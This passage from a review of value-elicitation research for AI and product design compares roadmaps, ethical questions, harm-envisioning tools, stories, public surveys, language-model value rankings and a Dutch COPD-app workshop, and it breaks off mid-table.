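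Each student or team planned the same product twice. They first wrote a product roadmap, a common company plan for which features to add over time, based on technical trends, competitors and what they thought customers needed. Several weeks later they answered three questions about the product, drawn from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, as in IEEE 7000. The three products are the case studies mentioned earlier in connection with that standard. The researchers counted an idea only the first time a student had it, so they did not count privacy again if it was already in the student's roadmap.

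| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical questions (new ideas only) |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Value ideas | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Classes of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Originality score (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The kinds of value changed too. In the roadmaps, 62% of value ideas were technical, such as ease of use and IT security, compared with 5% in the ethical task. Values that concern individuals, such as free time and control, rose from 19% to 51%, and social values, such as community and human contact, rose from 2% to 11%. Economic values stayed at about 15%. Environmental values rose from zero to 1.1%, and the only one Bednar and Spiekermann describe is a greener city in which bikes replace motor vehicles for food deliveries. Nobody working on the teddy bear considered the waste from putting electronics into a toy.

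The originality score measures how rare a student's ideas were among everyone who worked on the same product. If a student had k value ideas, and p₁ to p_k are the shares of participants who had each of them, the score is:

originality = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / k

Suppose a student had three ideas about the teddy bear, shared by 75%, 50% and 10% of the group. The average is 45%, so she scores 0.55. A score of 0.30 for the roadmaps means that, on average, about 70% of participants shared each idea, compared with 40% for the ethical task.

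The rule against counting repeats affects this score. Most students had already used the obvious ideas, such as IT security, in their roadmaps and could not score with them again, so the ideas left for the ethical task were bound to be rarer. The same rule makes the comparison of idea counts stricter, because it lowers the count for the ethical task. The number of classes covered has a different weakness, since 18 ideas will usually touch more classes than five, whatever prompted them. The shift in percentages is better evidence that the questions changed what students thought about.

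### How much of the difference comes from asking about harm

The zero for adverse effects is weak evidence against roadmaps, because a roadmap is a list of things to build and nobody had asked the students what could go wrong. The ethical questions did ask about this, and they also included instructions to consider indirect stakeholders and widespread use. According to *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, which analyses the same students' answers, the utilitarian question asked for every conceivable consequence for direct and indirect stakeholders. Anyone would expect such an instruction to produce longer lists of harms and of stakeholders.

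On the published averages, students had 12.4 more value ideas in the ethical task than in the roadmap. Even if all ten adverse effects count as value ideas, about 7.8 ideas in the ethical task were not about harm, compared with 5.4 in the roadmap. Looking for harm could therefore explain roughly four-fifths of the increase at most. The rest might be due to the ethical theories or to other causes.

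All the students did the roadmap first, so they had known the product for weeks when they began the ethical task. In between, they had six hours of teaching on the three theories and how to use them to find values, and they knew that an exam would follow. A developer who only reads the three questions may do less well. The ethical task also required students to write down the value behind each idea, whereas in the roadmap they mostly wrote down features, and the researchers had to judge whether a feature implied a value. The researchers classed "scheduling function" as a neutral feature, although the student who wrote it might have been thinking of the couriers' free time.

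Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the fixed order and advise caution with their significance tests. Their study had no third group asked only what could go wrong and for whom, so it can't show whether the theories add anything to the instruction to look for harm.

The study also uses students as a proxy for developers, and a roadmap as a proxy for everything developers plan. The students had solid training in computing and business, but a company with a telemedicine product would also have lawyers, a security team and a file of complaints. The researchers chose roadmaps because they are common in industry, but a value missing from a roadmap may well be in the company's privacy assessment. The values that appeared only in the ethical task may therefore be ones that developers omit, but confirming this would require checking the company's other documents and asking couriers, parents or patients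 whether they care about those values.

### Farsight

The harms people find when they look for them can depend on what they are shown. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested this with 42 people at Google who write prompts for AI features, mostly software engineers and product managers. The Farsight tool works inside the program where people write these prompts. It finds news reports about similar AI products that went wrong, and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the new feature, whom it might affect and how it might harm them. The full version arranges these suggestions in a tree that the user can edit and extend. A reduced version, Farsight Lite, shows only a warning symbol and a sidebar.

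For comparison, the researchers built a written envisioning guide from Microsoft's questions for anticipating harm and a published list of 20 kinds of harm. They asked everyone for as many harms as possible, including the most likely and the most severe, so the instruction can't explain the differences between the groups.

Twenty-eight participants used both the guide and one of two versions of Farsight, 14 per version, and half of each group started with the guide. They listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. They could keep harms that the language model had written if they agreed with them and would report them to colleagues. The increase therefore came partly from the model, and it shows that people accept suggested harms more readily than they come up with their own.

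Testing people without any tool gives better evidence about the participants themselves. Everyone spent up to ten minutes listing harms from a feature that summarises emails, then used one of the three aids on a different product, and then listed harms from a feature that summarises articles. On average, the 14 people who had used Farsight found 2.4 more harms than before, the 14 who had used Farsight Lite found 3.0 more, and the 14 who had used the guide found 0.1 fewer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the guide tired some people out, which would mean that fatigue explains part of Farsight's advantage. The second test came straight after the aid, so the study didn't measure whether the improvement lasts.

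Recordings of participants thinking aloud help to explain the change. At first, most started with a technical fault, such as an incorrect summary, and worked out whom it might harm. Afterwards, more of them started with a person using the feature for some purpose. The guide also had this effect, but the full version of Farsight had the strongest effect and led more people to consider indirect stakeholders. One suggestion that surprised participants was a one-line scenario in which a personnel department uses a toxic-comment filter to screen job applicants, a group that designers of such a filter would not normally consider.

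Participants disagreed, in effect, about whether indirect stakeholders count. When the tool suggested that students without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, some participants thought this was an important harm, while others objected that a product can't harm people who don't use it.

Seven raters, four of them among the paper's authors, scored the 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters for each harm. Their scores did not differ significantly between the aids, but the raters barely agreed with one another. Agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real difference in quality, in either direction.

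Farsight's users had one-line scenarios, news reports and ready-made harms, all tailored to the product, while the guide was general, so the experiment can't show which of these features mattered. Other trials of such tools give everyone a scenario, so they can't measure the scenario's effect. For example, in *AI LEGO* (2025), AI developers drafted a plan and colleagues then looked for harms in it, using either Google Docs or one of two versions of a new tool, with a written scenario in every case.

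### Adding only a story

Two experiments from 2025 come closer to isolating the effect of the scenario. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to fill in a form describing the benefits and harms of a consumer health system, such as a stress monitor. One group filled in the form right away. Another first read short stories, written by a language model, in which such a system helps or harms someone. The last group discussed the stories with simulated experts before filling in the form.

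The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types and measured how evenly the answers spread across them, using Shannon entropy. If p is the share of answers that fall into a type, entropy is the sum over all types of:

−p × log₂(p)

The entropy is zero when every answer falls into one type and about 4.1 when answers are spread evenly over all 17. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

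| Group | Entropy for harms | Equivalent number of harm types | Equivalent number of benefit types (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 2.33 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Story | 2.93 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Story and discussion | 3.70 | 13.0 | 14.6 |

Without a story, 79% of the harms concerned health and well-being, loss of a service, or privacy. The stories widened the range of both benefits and harms, so they did more than make people suspicious.

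Some of this breadth may have come from the stories themselves. Zhao and colleagues print an example of the simulations behind the stories, in which a device flags a patient for "possible emotional masking" and attributes it to his culture. Participants later said the stories drew their attention to missing cultural context and to the masking of feelings. If they were repeating what they had read, the stories had supplied these concerns rather than drawn them out. The discussion group could also have borrowed from its simulated experts, and it was the only group to mention cultural harms. The coders' agreement was also moderate, at 0.44 on the same kind of scale as Farsight's raters. Most participants were university people with technical backgrounds, not patients or developers with a product to plan.

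For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited 29 practitioners who weren't keen on responsible AI (RAI). Each filled in two parts of Microsoft's fairness assessment form for their own project, one about access to resources and opportunities and the other about stereotyping and demeaning outputs. They did one part without help. For the other, they saw two stories about harm from their own system, either plain ones or what the researchers call sticky stories.

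A language model wrote both kinds of story. It produced the plain ones from a single prompt and the sticky ones through a longer procedure of finding stakeholders whom developers tend to overlook, discarding predictable plots and adding detail. In one sticky story, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The only employee who needs the accessible lift uses it so seldom that the system keeps postponing its maintenance, and he ends up trapped in it for hours.

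Plain stories had almost no effect. Participants who read them spent 8.3 minutes on the task with stories and 7.5 minutes without, and added an average of 0.3 categories of harm to those they had already listed. Those who read sticky stories went from 5.4 minutes without stories to 16.6 with them, and added an average of 1.4 categories. Several readers of plain stories skimmed them, and one wrote on the form only that the harms were as the scenarios described. One reader of sticky stories initially denied that stereotyping applied to his system, but added stereotyping harms after reading a story that reminded him of his wife's country.

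Nahar and colleagues assigned the two kinds of story at random, so the gap between them is fairly convincing, even though the groups were small (13 and 16 people, judging from the reported averages). The sticky group had listed fewer categories at the start and so had more room to add new ones, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. It is less clear how either kind compares with no story, because everyone did the part without a story first and each part concerned a different aspect of fairness.

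The finding about plain stories may also be out of date. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and judged only 2% of its single-prompt stories to be concrete. A current model might well write a concrete story from a single prompt. The result is better read as a warning about vague scenarios, which people also write.

Five participants were already committed to responsible AI, and the kind of story made little difference to how they worked. This suggests that some of the benefit of a good scenario comes from getting reluctant people to think for ten more minutes. Nobody tested whether the extra time would have been enough without the story.

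Neither experiment settles whether scenarios bring out values that developers would otherwise have omitted. Nahar and colleagues had developers list harms for their own projects with and without a scenario, but they asked only about fairness harms and always ran the condition without the scenario first. No published experiment appears to have had developers list values for their own product with and without a scenario, in random order, and then checked the added values with the people affected.

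### Questionnaires and photographs

In *Elicitation of situated values*, Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011) explored with six people in the Netherlands whether concrete situations bring out different values from abstract questions when people talk about their own lives. The study was preparation for software to help people negotiate job contracts. By situated values they mean values as they apply in a particular setting. For example, someone may value privacy in general but give it up to be safe in a nursing home.

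For a week, participants each took at least ten photographs of what mattered to them at work and at home, and labelled the photos in their own words. They then filled in the Portrait Value Questionnaire, a standard psychological test in which people say how much they resemble someone who, for example, likes surprises and wants an exciting life. The next day they explained their photographs in an interview. The researchers matched the labels and interview remarks to the ten broad values in the questionnaire, so that "fun" counted as hedonism and "freedom" as self-direction.

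Most values turned up with all three methods, but the interviews and the questionnaire each missed some. One man talked at length about results, recognition and pride in his work, yet achievement was not among his important values on the questionnaire. Another scored high on power but never mentioned it. Universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people and for nature, was important to four of the six according to the questionnaire, but only one of them came near it in the interview, when he spoke of being tolerant towards his children.

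The photographs also showed what a value meant to someone. One participant's picture was taken in a traffic jam, because time alone in the car with music was his chance to relax, a detail a designer would not have learned from a list of values. Several participants found it hard to label a picture with one word, and two wrote whole sentences instead, so a method that depends on people naming their values would have worked poorly with them.

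These findings are only suggestive, because there were six participants and the researchers did the matching themselves. Universalism could be missing because people claim values on a questionnaire that they don't live by. It could also be missing because of the task, since people are unlikely to photograph a concern for humanity during an ordinary day. If the task is the reason, prompts about daily life would also miss some values. For example, a patient who reads a scenario about her medical file may describe which doctor should see what, but never mention the electricity the system uses or the patients at other clinics.

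### Whether more ideas means better coverage

All the experiments with digital products measure the length or variety of the lists people produce, or the rarity of their entries. A developer needs to know a list's coverage, which is the share of the values affected people consider relevant that the list includes. A list can grow much longer with little gain in coverage. Suppose the patients of a clinic hold ten values relevant to its note-writing system. A roadmap contains five values, four of which are among the patients' ten. A longer exercise produces 18 values, five of which are among the ten. The list is more than three times as long, but coverage has risen only from 40% to 50%, and someone has to sort out the 13 entries that are not among the patients' values.

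Bednar and Spiekermann defend counting value ideas because any of them might prove useful later and a team need not adopt them all. That is reasonable for brainstorming, but less so when the list has to become a specification, where each surplus principle competes for space with one that somebody needs. Farsight sometimes produced far-fetched ideas, such as swindlers using a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this idea useless, while others said such ideas helped them think more widely. One worried that a stream of alarming possibilities could use up people's limited "empathy quota".

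Rarity is no better as a guide. If every student mentions that patients want to keep their diagnoses private, the idea gets a low originality score, even though patients may care about privacy most. An idea that only one student mentions gets a high score, whether it is perceptive or silly.

The students' environmental blind spot shows that a long list of values can still have gaps. The utilitarian question, which came first, produced 9.3 new value ideas on average, virtue ethics 5.9, and duty ethics, which came last, 2.5. A falling count like this can mean that a team has run out of what its members are inclined to think of, even if it hasn't nearly covered the subject. Bednar and Spiekermann can't tell whether their instructions or the ethical theories caused the blind spot. A one-line reminder to consider the natural environment, which could go on an Envisioning Card, might have improved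 coverage more than another dozen ideas.

*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* provides some evidence on coverage by comparing the students' answers with 11 themes that recur in 84 policy documents on AI. The students touched on all 11 for every product, except sustainability for the telemedicine platform and transparency for the teddy bear. They also named many values that are not on the list, such as courage in children who always have a digital companion. But they kept returning to familiar values, and more than half of the students mentioned privacy in the duty-ethics task alone. Policy documents are also a weak standard for judging coverage, since they leave out any value that institutions have overlooked.

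Only the people affected can supply a better standard. Wang and colleagues say they would ideally have had members of the affected groups, or experts in the relevant field, judge the harms in their study, but used researchers because they lacked time and money.

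## Scenario writing and surveys with the public

Surveys can reach hundreds of people who have no part in building AI, and some researchers ask those people to write the scenarios themselves. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers from the previous ten years that used scenarios to explore a new technology. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what stakeholders need and value. The others aimed to help marginalised groups imagine technology for themselves (12), provoke ethical reflection (10), anticipate threats (10) or explore reactions to a novel device (5).

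Barnett and colleagues also graded how much say participants had. In 21 papers, participants only ranked, rated or commented, and in 19 of those, experts alone had written the scenarios. Participants mostly react to the events a scenario contains, so a concern that the experts overlooked may never come up. People without technical or professional expertise wrote all the scenarios in about a fifth of the papers reviewed. The review sorts papers by aim and method and doesn't assess whether scenarios worked better than plain questions.

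### Stories about chatbots and the news

In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked members of the public in the United States to write fiction about how personal chatbots might affect individuals or society, for better or worse. They suspected that stories could reveal values that are hard to measure directly. Each story had to be at least 1,000 characters long and include a time and place, characters with motives, and events that led to an effect. Writers then explained, in at least 50 words, why the effect mattered to them and how it related to their idea of a good society.

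Of the 135 people who took part, 15 wrote about something else. Another 14 withdrew after the researchers contacted them about stories that a detector had flagged as probably AI-written. The researchers developed themes while reading the remaining 106 stories and recorded which themes each story contained.

Forty-seven stories described a benefit to individuals, such as encouragement, companionship or time saved, and 40 described a harm to individuals, such as isolation, a lost job or fading skills. Twenty-six described harm to society, but only five described a benefit to it. Some writers worried about what ought to remain human. One explained that a person "can't be defined by their resume". Kieslich and colleagues consider this concern missing from earlier risk assessments.

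A few ideas each came from a single writer, including a story in which chatbots lead people to abandon religion. Asking many people makes it more likely that rare ideas like this will come up. If one person in 106 has a concern, a random group of ten from the same pool has less than a one in ten chance of including that person.

The study is weaker evidence about values than its design suggests. The researchers counted effects and used participants' explanations of values mainly as quotations to illustrate those effects. All participants wrote a story before answering the question about values, so it is unclear how they would have answered without writing one. They had also read a description of chatbots that listed problems with accuracy, privacy and bias, and some may have repeated what they read.

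The differences between groups of writers are weaker still. White participants described harms more often than others did (59% against 44%), but this was the only statistically significant result in 18 tests (nine characteristics for each of two outcomes), and chance alone would produce about one. People who had experienced discrimination more often were less likely to describe benefits (39% against 51%), but the difference was not significant.

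In a companion study, *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked people in the European Union to write stories, set five years in the future, about harm from generative AI in the news. They kept 119 of 156 stories after removing those that were off topic or probably AI-written. News consumers wrote 35 of these, content creators such as journalists and copywriters wrote 41, and people working in information technology wrote 43. The researchers told participants to choose a main character from their own group.

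Nearly every story involved a decline in the quality of news, and all three groups often described job losses and misinformation. Consumers wrote more about mental harm and not knowing what to trust. Content creators went into the most detail about journalism. Hacking came up mainly among the technology workers, who also proposed the most technical fixes.

The researchers then asked each writer whether a proposed legal duty to label AI-generated content would have changed their story. Among content creators, 29% thought it would have no effect, compared with 18% of technology workers and 15% of consumers. Some pointed out that a malicious character would ignore the rule. A developer could similarly test a draft principle by asking the people who raised a concern whether the principle would have prevented what they feared.

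### The harms of going without AI

For *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited to balance ethnic groups and ages. The researchers described two fictional technologies, one much like the chatbots of the time and one five to ten years away with expert-level knowledge. Participants listed tasks for each and picked the one they thought AI would change most. They described the benefits of using AI for that task, the harm if someone misused it and the harm if it worked badly. They then described the benefits and harms of never building AI for that task.

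Few risk assessments include this last question, and it drew a different kind of answer. About 43% of participants said people would grow more without AI, for example by learning skills or relying more on one another. One thought that people who had to buy their own groceries would "go outside and interact in society". But 33% thought that going without AI would hold people back, often by wasting their time on tedious work. Both groups cared about human potential but disagreed about whether AI would help it.

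In the end, 83% wanted someone to develop the use they had picked. Their ratings of the harm of going without it predicted this answer better (coefficient 0.27 on standardised scales) than their ratings of the harm from misuse (−0.08) or poor performance (−0.12). However, the questions about going without AI came immediately before the final decision, which may have given them extra weight.

The coding probably favoured common ideas. Three researchers coded about a quarter of the answers and built the categories from them, and OpenAI's GPT-4 applied those categories to the rest. GPT-4's agreement with the researchers was fairly good, at 0.66 for misuse and 0.67 for poor performance. But an idea that appeared only in the answers GPT-4 coded had no category of its own.

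### What the public adds and what it leaves out

Mun and colleagues compared the harms their participants named with a framework that Solaiman and colleagues had developed with experts in 2023. Participants added distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress to the framework, or described them in more detail than it did. They rarely mentioned two of the experts' concerns, environmental costs and data labour, which is the work of people who label and clean training data. Environmental harm from misuse was named by 1.4%, and environmental harm from poor performance by 1.7%. One of those answers was about AI hindering the fight against climate change rather than the electricity AI uses. Nobody in the European news study mentioned environmental costs, although its instructions directed attention to the media.

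*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Reddit posts written without prompting from researchers. The paper identifies four kinds of privacy harm where the AI Risk Repository, a large expert list from MIT, has a single category. Reddit users also described grief after a company discontinued their AI companion, a harm missing from every expert list the paper reviewed. They rarely wrote about environmental damage or the concentration of power. The paper notes that people often can't connect such large-scale harms to a particular product.

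This makes it risky to assume that people don't care about harms they don't mention. Someone who loses a companion notices at once, but a chat window doesn't show how much water a data centre uses. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) adds that people may lack the vocabulary to report the harms they meet. A developer who dropped environmental impact because no participant raised it could be omitting a value that many of them hold.

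Whether the public's additions count as new depends on which expert list they are compared with. Solaiman and colleagues' framework has a category for trustworthiness and autonomy, so distrust may be a detail within it. Mun and colleagues argue that regulators and academics have largely overlooked psychological harm, but a 2024 taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues includes it, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). As with the German Covid app, much of what people added was detail about familiar values, such as the four kinds of privacy harm.

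### What people ask for without a scenario

An open question without a scenario gives a rough idea of what people mention unprompted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, an international survey of English-speaking online workers. Respondents had written two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. The researchers matched the answers to an existing list of values, which they adapted to cover topics such as how human a model should seem.

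| Value | Share of respondents asking for it |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Helpfulness and friendliness | 23% |
| Usefulness as a tool | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Safety from harm | 21% |
| Fairness and social justice | 12% |
| Privacy | 2% |
| Protecting the environment | 1% |

The question probably explains the low figure for privacy. Respondents were describing a model's behaviour, and many may think of privacy as the company's responsibility. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as what first came to mind, and warn that people may not mention things they take for granted. The question also invited people to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, such as professional help and storytelling, which partly explains why 12% asked for some form of customisation.

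Even the most popular value had several meanings. Some respondents wanted claims backed by expert consensus, others wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted facts that others might find offensive. A model that satisfies one of these preferences may violate another. Respondents also disagreed about whether a model should seem human, with 131 in favour, 76 against and 22 whose views were mixed or unclear. Coding the answers involved much judgement, since two people coding the same answers reached an agreement of only 0.49.

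The researchers also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with language models. Twelve included factual claims from the model, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user preferred the response with the most mistakes. The sample is small, but it illustrates how preference labels can reward false answers even when people most often ask for truthfulness.

### Practitioners, the public and language models

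In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Jakesch and colleagues surveyed 140 AI practitioners and a sample of 607 people that matched the US population on census characteristics. In one task, respondents chose the five most important of 12 values for AI. Privacy, safety, transparency and accountability were in both groups' top five. Practitioners also included fairness, which they put first overall, while the public included performance, meaning how well the system does its job. When asked about specific settings, such as medicine and banking, both groups rated privacy highest and largely agreed on how to resolve conflicts between values.

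Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, gave the same tasks to language models. They screened 23 models, compared 15 with the two groups, and studied in depth the eight that answered most consistently. They asked each question 50 times per model, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items, and d is the difference between the ranks that the model and the group give an item. Identical rankings score 1. Swapping the second and eighth values in one of two identical rankings of 12 values lowers the correlation to about 0.75.

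Yamani and colleagues conclude that the models generally agreed more with practitioners than with the public. Averaging their published figures for the eight models gives a more mixed picture:

| Task | Correlation with the US sample | Correlation with practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing five of 12 values | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Rating values in four settings | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Resolving conflicts between values | 0.84 | 0.86 |

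When the models chose from an abstract list, their choices were clearly closer to the practitioners' priorities than to the public's. When they were given a specific setting or conflict, their choices were about equally close to both. The public's answers were also about three years old by then, and people's views may have changed since.

The models also ranked requirements for realistic products, such as a system for monitoring blood sugar. In three of the four settings they ranked performance first or second, although they had usually chosen privacy and fairness over performance when asked to choose between them. A team that relied on a model's stated values could therefore misjudge which requirements the model would rank highest.

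### Models as writers and substitute stakeholders

Researchers already use language models to write scenarios, although only two of the 59 papers in the review did so. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) has a model write a story about harm from AI in the news, then rewrite it as if a particular law were in force. The instructions forbid analysis, solutions and characters who reflect on events. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) uses scenarios as a starting point for naming possible remedies and who should carry them out.

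*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) used ChatGPT to write four value scenarios about robots in care, education and the home. The researchers deleted any mention of moral values before asking participants which values they saw in each scenario. This stops people from simply repeating the words of the story. But ChatGPT still influenced who appears in the story and what happens to them. If a scenario about a care robot never mentions the cleaner whom the robot's camera also records, readers are unlikely to think of her.

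Replacing the participants as well is much riskier. When the eight models in the in-depth study chose five values, six of the 12 accounted for nearly 98% of their choices. The other six, including performance, dignity and sustainability, shared the rest. Some of this uniformity arose because the researchers had picked these models for their consistency. Still, a developer who ran one of them 50 times instead of surveying 50 people would have received much the same list every time. That list would also have been close to the one practitioners already had, so it would have done little to identify values they had missed.

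These models date from around 2024, and the task was to choose from a fixed list. Models may do better when they come up with their own concerns, as the one in Farsight did when it suggested harms that surprised its users. Developers can use such suggestions to decide what to ask about, but people still need to confirm that a concern matters to them. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025) likewise argues that AI and outside experts should not entirely replace scenarios written by ordinary users, which often imply useful information that they don't state.

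Survey participants can also submit stories written by AI. Both of Kieslich's studies blocked pasting into the answer box, but the researchers still removed more than a dozen probably AI-written stories from each. Such stories have probably become harder to detect since then. If researchers miss them, they may mistake the priorities in AI-written stories for the public's.

### Whether developers would have missed the same things

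Comparing the values people raise with expert lists doesn't show whether developers omit those values, because a developer's plan for one product may include more or fewer values than a general expert taxonomy. Surveys of the public rarely include developers, and those that do seldom ask about a product the developers are working on.

The European news study comes closest, because technology workers did the same task as everyone else. Kieslich and colleagues recorded addiction, damaged reputations, mental harm, lost revenue and breaches of copyright in stories by consumers or content creators, but in none of the 43 by technology workers. These may be concerns that developers overlook. The coding leaves some doubt, however. The paper illustrates harm to well-being with a technology worker's story about a man who faces public outrage over something he says he didn't do, which sounds a lot like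 a damaged reputation.

Chance could also explain some of the gaps. If 5% of technology workers would write about a given harm, there is an 11% chance that none of 43 would, and if 2% would, the chance is 42%. The instructions had an effect too, because people writing a story about a technology worker have less reason to dwell on a reader's addiction or a freelancer's income. The technology workers in the sample also worked in information technology, which is not the same as building AI for a newsroom.

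## Workshops with affected people and professionals

Workshops give people much more room than surveys do to explain their answers, argue with one another and tell the researchers that a question makes no sense.

*Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), by Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, describes an attempt to derive rules for an AI system's advice from value scenarios. The test case was Aerial, a phone app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that worsens over time and causes sudden flare-ups. Patients answer questions about their symptoms and measure their blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. The app estimates the probability of a flare-up and gives advice, which ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a doctor immediately. Sending patients to the doctor too readily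 adds to the load on the health service, but if the app waits too long, a patient may end up in hospital.

### From three scenarios to ten values

The researchers first held a focus group with a general practitioner (GP), a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients. They used the participants' stories to create two fictional characters and write three value scenarios, a story form that comes from Value Sensitive Design. All three scenarios were about responsibility, the focus group's main concern.

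Three of the researchers' colleagues, chosen because they were available, then discussed the scenarios for two hours. For each scenario, a facilitator asked how the app should behave and why, and what else mattered in the situation. Participants wrote down their thoughts alone for five minutes before anyone spoke, so that the most talkative person would not decide the topic. They also had a list of common healthcare values to help them express their thoughts.

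One participant said that the app shouldn't send a patient to the doctor "for every cough". The group then discussed smokers, whose symptoms may be worse because of their habit. They asked whether it was fair to send smokers to the doctor more often than patients who looked after themselves, some of whom might also want a doctor's support. One participant thought that smokers would hide their habit if they felt judged, and that they had a right to keep it private. Another pointed out that an app that ignored smoking might relieve symptoms without addressing their cause.

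The researchers identified ten values in the transcripts and notes: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. They report that each scenario started new discussions, but no group answered the same questions without scenarios, so there is no way to tell how much the scenarios added.

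Unusually, the developers' plans for this app are on record. In *An autonomous mobile system for the management of COPD*, van der Heijden, Lucas and colleagues (2013) set out to improve patients' quality of life, help them manage their own disease and relieve health workers. To protect patients' privacy, they also encrypted the data the phone sent. The developers had therefore planned for at least four of the ten values (well-being, autonomy, pressure on healthcare and privacy) more than a decade before the workshop. They are more likely to have omitted fairness between smokers and non-smokers, since none of the eight questions in the 2013 version of the app concerned smoking.

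### A board for deciding what the app may advise

The researchers next had to make the values specific enough to guide advice. They chose autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare, and divided each into measurable things that strengthen or weaken it, which they call contributors. Pain and stress, for example, are contributors to well-being. The researchers took the contributors from published research because professionals who know a field well often don't know the tested ways of measuring its values.

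A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD took part in the second workshop. Each of them sorted through a set of contributor cards and picked three, and the group then agreed on a joint top three. They placed these on a board in order of importance, leaving larger gaps where one mattered much more than the next. Each contributor also had a scale with five levels. For every level, the group put down a coloured chip to show what the app could acceptably advise:

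- green for care at home without medication
- yellow for self-treatment with medication
- red for contacting a health professional the same day

The cards included pain but not shortness of breath, so the participants wrote shortness of breath on a blank card and made it one of their top three. They explained that it is a frequent symptom of COPD, while pain is usually less relevant. The researchers had no scale for shortness of breath, so the group used the urgency scale.

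This is a clear omission from the cards that the TNO researchers had prepared from the literature. The people who built the app did not make the same omission, since the first question in the 2013 version is whether the patient has been more breathless than usual. The participants filled the gap because they had a blank card, not because of anything in a value scenario.

Therapy adherence (whether patients follow their treatment) was also in the top three. The paper is inconsistent about the remaining one. It lists lifestyle among the three, but later reports that the group left it out because it overlapped with adherence.

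The participants then considered what the app should do when the contributors pointed to different advice. They wanted the most cautious recommendation to prevail, because they preferred to prevent illness and stay on the safe side. If green counts as 1, yellow as 2 and red as 3, their rule is:

advice = the highest of the numbers for the separate contributors

Suppose a patient's breathlessness and lifestyle are both rated green, but her poor adherence is rated red. Under the rule, she should contact a professional. An average would give 1.7, which is closest to yellow, and no weighted sum of the three numbers can reproduce the rule in every case. The order of importance on the board also has no effect under the rule, since a red chip on the least important card counts as much as one on the most important. A developer who had recorded only the ranking would have built a different app from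 the one the participants described.

The group also refused to let staff shortages affect the advice. In the first workshop, TNO's colleagues had wanted to spare doctors unnecessary visits, but people who work in healthcare said that a staff shortage should not limit a patient's care. This was partly because they considered shortages of staff and medication uncommon for COPD. One of them said the situation would be entirely different for cancer, where medication shortages are more common. A developer given only the rule "ignore shortages" would not know that the participants might change their minds if shortages arose.

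Ziegfeld and colleagues did not train a model on the results or change the app, and they leave open how to represent the results in a mathematical model. The rule for combining advice is easy to program, but other parts are much harder to quantify. For example, care at home may make a patient feel independent at first and unsupported later, so the effect of the same advice on autonomy and well-being can reverse. Patients and insurers may also want different things from the app.

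In the longer term, TNO aims to develop a "moral model", which its page *Developing moral models for AI systems* describes as a specification of values that a system such as a self-driving car could use to calculate the right behaviour. Waag's *participatieve methoden voor alignment van taalmodellen* describes a project that began in January 2026 and will test a participatory method for building values into GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that TNO is developing with partners.

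### What other groups reacted to

Other studies gave participants different material. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) worked with the editors of a Nordic online encyclopaedia that was developing a chatbot to answer questions from its articles. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, asked members of four historically marginalised groups in the United States what they found inappropriate in chatbots' answers. *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (Verdiesen and Dignum, 2022) gave experts a military scenario.

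| | Participants | Prompt | Who worded the values or rules | What reached a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegfeld and colleagues | Three colleagues, then three health professionals, one of them with COPD | Three value scenarios, then cards and a board | Mostly the facilitator and researchers | Nothing |
| Enni and colleagues | Four senior editors in each of two workshops | 20 answers to real users and four provocative ones | Editors and researchers together | A new format for the chatbot's answers |
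| Bergman and colleagues | 44 people in eight focus groups | Six to ten chatbot dialogues per session | Researchers, from participants' comments | Nothing |
| Verdiesen and Dignum | 14 experts in two online sessions, with usable results from 12 | One scenario with fixed options | Researchers, in a list prepared beforehand | Nothing |

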